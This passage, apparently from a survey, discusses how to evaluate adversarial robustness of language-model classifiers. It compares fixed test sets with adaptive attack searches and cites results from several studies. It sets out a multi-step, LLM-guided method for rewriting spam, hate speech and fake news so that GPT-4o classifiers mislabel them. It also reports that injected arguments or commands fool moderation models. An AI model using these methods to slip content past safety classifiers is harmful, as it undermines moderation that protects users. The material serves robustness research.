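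An attack's success rate depends on how many rounds the attack runs. Suppose that attacks on one model succeed 10% of the time after 10 rounds and 60% after 1,000, while attacks on another succeed 20% and 40% of the time. The first model looks more robust in the short test and less robust in the long one. A fixed set of examples corresponds to a single attempt made without using the tested model.

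The IMDb results show that clean accuracy may be a poor measure of robustness to attacks. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 86.1% of unaltered reviews correctly, and the largest at least 95.5%. GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model with over fifty times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. The researchers used different attack strengths for different tasks, so the success rates on IMDb and spam can't be compared.

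Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. Within five rounds, the attack's success rates on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds they fell below 5%. The larger models kept most of their robustness when Howe and colleagues moved the added string from the end of a spam example to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted the attack when the string was at the beginning.

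More adversarial training also increases the computation needed for an attack, but the attacker's computation grows proportionally less than the developer's. For each model size tested on the spam task, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate, but by less than a factor of two. Larger models took more computation to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that this could eventually favour the defender if the trend continues.

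### Attacks guided by a language model's answers

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested prompted models instead of fine-tuned classifiers. The models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, had to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The attack sees only the label that the target gives, and other copies of a language model do the rest of the work:

1. One copy explains why the target probably classified the message as, for example, spam.
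2. A second copy uses the explanation to write instructions for changing the message.
3. A third rewrites the message accordingly.
4. A fourth scores how similar the new message is to the original.
5. If the target still gives the right answer, or the similarity is too low, the program repeats the process with this feedback, up to eight times.

Sultana and colleagues call this version "dynamic". Their "static" version uses less computation: one copy receives the same general instructions each time and works out the changes itself. The name is misleading because this version also receives feedback after each attempt on whether it fooled the target, which makes it an adaptive attack too.

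They compared both with PromptAttack, an earlier method that makes typos, replaces words or paraphrases a text without analysing why the target model gave its answer. The table shows attack success rates against GPT-4o on messages that it classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | PromptAttack | "Static" version | "Dynamic" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
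| Other spam | 0.0% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 0.0% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% |

Tests using only PromptAttack would have suggested that these GPT-4o classifiers were almost impossible to fool. The newer attacks succeeded more often, but feedback doesn't fully explain the difference, because these attacks also make larger changes and often succeeded on the first attempt.

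Some of the successful attacks may not be valid. A language model judged how similar each rewrite was to the original. When the judge was Llama-3-70B, it gave high scores to many texts from the "static" version that were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. If a rewrite removes the offer from a spam message, "not spam" may be the right answer.

The attack on GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per message in the "dynamic" version and 1.5 cents in the "static" one. At those prices, attacking as many texts as AdvGLUE's sentiment test contains would cost about $99 or $21, so money is not a serious obstacle to testing one model this way.

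### Single proposals and full searches in JevAdvBench

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of what searching adds. They attacked Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers a question about a text with a probability, one of several options, or a level on a scale. Online services use such models to decide automatically whether to block a message or approve a request.

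The benchmark has 862 questions and twelve kinds of attack. In most kinds, a language model proposes 24 edits at a time, the program tries each one on Jev, and the language model uses the results to propose the next edits. Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly. They also repeated unaltered questions to see how often Jev's answer changed without an edit, and only 0.17% of the repeated answers were wrong.

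In a sample of 465 combinations of a question and an attack, the first proposed edit changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 13.1% of cases, and the full search did so in 43.2%. For typos, synonyms and paraphrases, the first proposed edit worked in only 0.8% of cases, which would be one out of 120.

The next table shows seven of the twelve attacks. "Before review" includes edits that a later check rejected because they changed the correct answer. The last column gives the range for eight other models, which were tested on the edits found against Jev, with no new search for each model.

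| Edit | Most queries allowed | Success on Jev, before review | Success on Jev, after review | Success on eight other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and other character edits | 1,024 | 41.2% | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 27.5% | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| Paraphrase of a sentence | 64 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |
| New order of the answer options | 128 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% to 4.9% |
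| Irrelevant background added | 96 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 47.5% to 87.1% |
| Flawed argument added | 96 | 79.6% | 77.2% | 55.0% to 96.0% |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 96 | 93.1% | 92.0% | 52.8% to 89.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits barely affect Jev. That conclusion is fair for synonyms and paraphrases, which had little effect even after a search for effective ones. Typos worked on almost a quarter of the questions, but successful searches needed a median of 578 queries. Typos may also look stronger than paraphrases partly because the typo search could make sixteen times as many attempts.

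The more damaging attacks add text that argues for a wrong answer or demands one. In one example, Jev must identify what a customer needs to know about how many virtual cards they can create per day. The right option is "limit", but Jev answers "balance" with at least 96% confidence once the text includes an argument that the number depends on the customer's balance. AdvGLUE has few examples like this, so a model that does well on it could still be easy to mislead.

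The search targeted only Jev, and the other eight models were tested on the fixed set of edits it found. Typos fooled Jev about two to four times as often as they fooled the others. A search against one of the other models would probably find typos that work on it, so this gap doesn't show that Jev is unusually sensitive to spelling. Hu and colleagues rightly describe the other models' rates as lower bounds.

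The fixed edits were still informative where they succeeded. The added arguments fooled several of the other models more often than they fooled Jev, and a separate search for each model could only have found more failures. A high error rate on valid fixed examples therefore proves that a model has a weakness, but a model with a low error rate may still not be robust.

### The case for fixed sets

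A fixed set can only overestimate worst-case accuracy, which is a reason to attack every model separately, but the JevAdvBench results also show why that is difficult. The review removed about two thirds of the apparent success rate for synonyms, so most of the errors the search seemed to find were not real.

Invalid edits can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose that for 10% of the source sentences, the rules accidentally permit an edit that reverses the meaning. A perfect model would correctly change its answer for those edits, but a thorough search would count the changes as errors and report 90% accuracy. A search against a poor model would more often stop at a valid edit that causes an error before it reached an invalid one. Invalid edits can therefore lower the best models' scores the most, as wrong labels can in a fixed set.

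Checking labels takes less work with a fixed set. If five annotators each label its 1,000 sentences, they make 5,000 judgements, however many models are tested. If attacks on ten models each produced 1,000 different successes, checking them all would take 50,000 judgements. Hu and colleagues used language models to review the edits, and the results were uncertain. On 52 edits that another language model labelled separately, the stricter stage of the review matched that model's labels only 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. The overall success rate on Jev falls from 46.3% to 32.3% if rejected edits are counted as failed attacks instead of being left out.

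A fixed set also takes much less computation to run. The searches against Jev took just over a million queries, while sending each accepted edit once takes 5,586. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the genetic search took more than three hours for 1,000 film reviews. Small research groups can run a fixed set on dozens of models, or on every new version of one model.

When every model gets the same inputs, no model faces a more skilful attacker than another. The thermometer defence, for example, faced a more skilful attacker when outsiders attacked it. Developers also have little reason to attack their own models as hard as an outsider would.

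Researchers can also repeat a test on fixed examples exactly if the model is still available. A search that depends on random choices or another language model's suggestions may find different examples the second time. Publishing the successful examples partly solves this, because other researchers can confirm that those examples fool the model even if they can't reproduce the search.

These advantages make a fixed set useful for comparing models on known kinds of error, checking whether an update has made a model worse, and quickly ruling out models that fail even without a targeted search, but they do not make it a test of security.

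### Using both kinds of test

A combined test can start from the same source sentences and try the stored variants first. If the model gets one wrong, the attack on that sentence has succeeded. Otherwise, the test searches for new variants under rules that also permit the stored ones. Accuracy after the search therefore can't be higher than accuracy on the stored variants, and the difference shows how many more sentences fail when the attack is aimed at the model being tested.

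Researchers can also use the stored variants to check the search. If a model scores 80% under a separate search that doesn't use the stored variants, but only 67% on the variants themselves, the search has missed errors it was allowed to find. The researchers should improve the search before making any claim about robustness.

When researchers run several attacks on a model, Athalye and colleagues recommend using the most successful attack for each input, instead of reporting the one attack that does best on average. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 40 of 100 sentences and another on the last 40. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, but the model is right on only 20 sentences under both, so 20% is the better estimate of worst-case accuracy. A fixed set with several variants of each source sentence allows the same calculation without extra model runs.

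Evaluators should then check the successful examples for every model by the same rules, without knowing which model each example fooled, and record how many they reject. If the search stopped at an invalid example, it should resume, because it may still find a valid one. For small models and simple substitutions, a certified accuracy can show how much further a stronger attack might lower the model's accuracy.

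A published result should give enough detail for someone else to test the claim. For a sentiment classifier, that could look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Replace up to 15% of the words, using a published list of substitutes; no words added or removed |
| Attacker's access | The attacker knows the model's design and any defence, and sees the score for each label, but doesn't have the parameters |
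| Budget | Up to 1,000 queries per sentence, with accuracy also given after 10 and 100; a list of all the attacks tried |
| Label checks | Three new annotators label every successful example without seeing the official answer; the number rejected |

The attacker's access has to be realistic. Athalye and colleagues say that researchers who claim a model is robust should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and how it was trained, and can send it queries. Researchers should also state whether those queries return scores or only a label.

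They also object to claims that depend on an artificial limit on the attacker's computation. If an attack takes one second on one model and ten on another, the second model is slower to attack but no more robust. A report should therefore use the computation budget to describe how hard the researchers tried. The budget can be part of the claim itself only if something enforces it, for example if a service blocks users after a certain number of queries and an attacker can't open another account.
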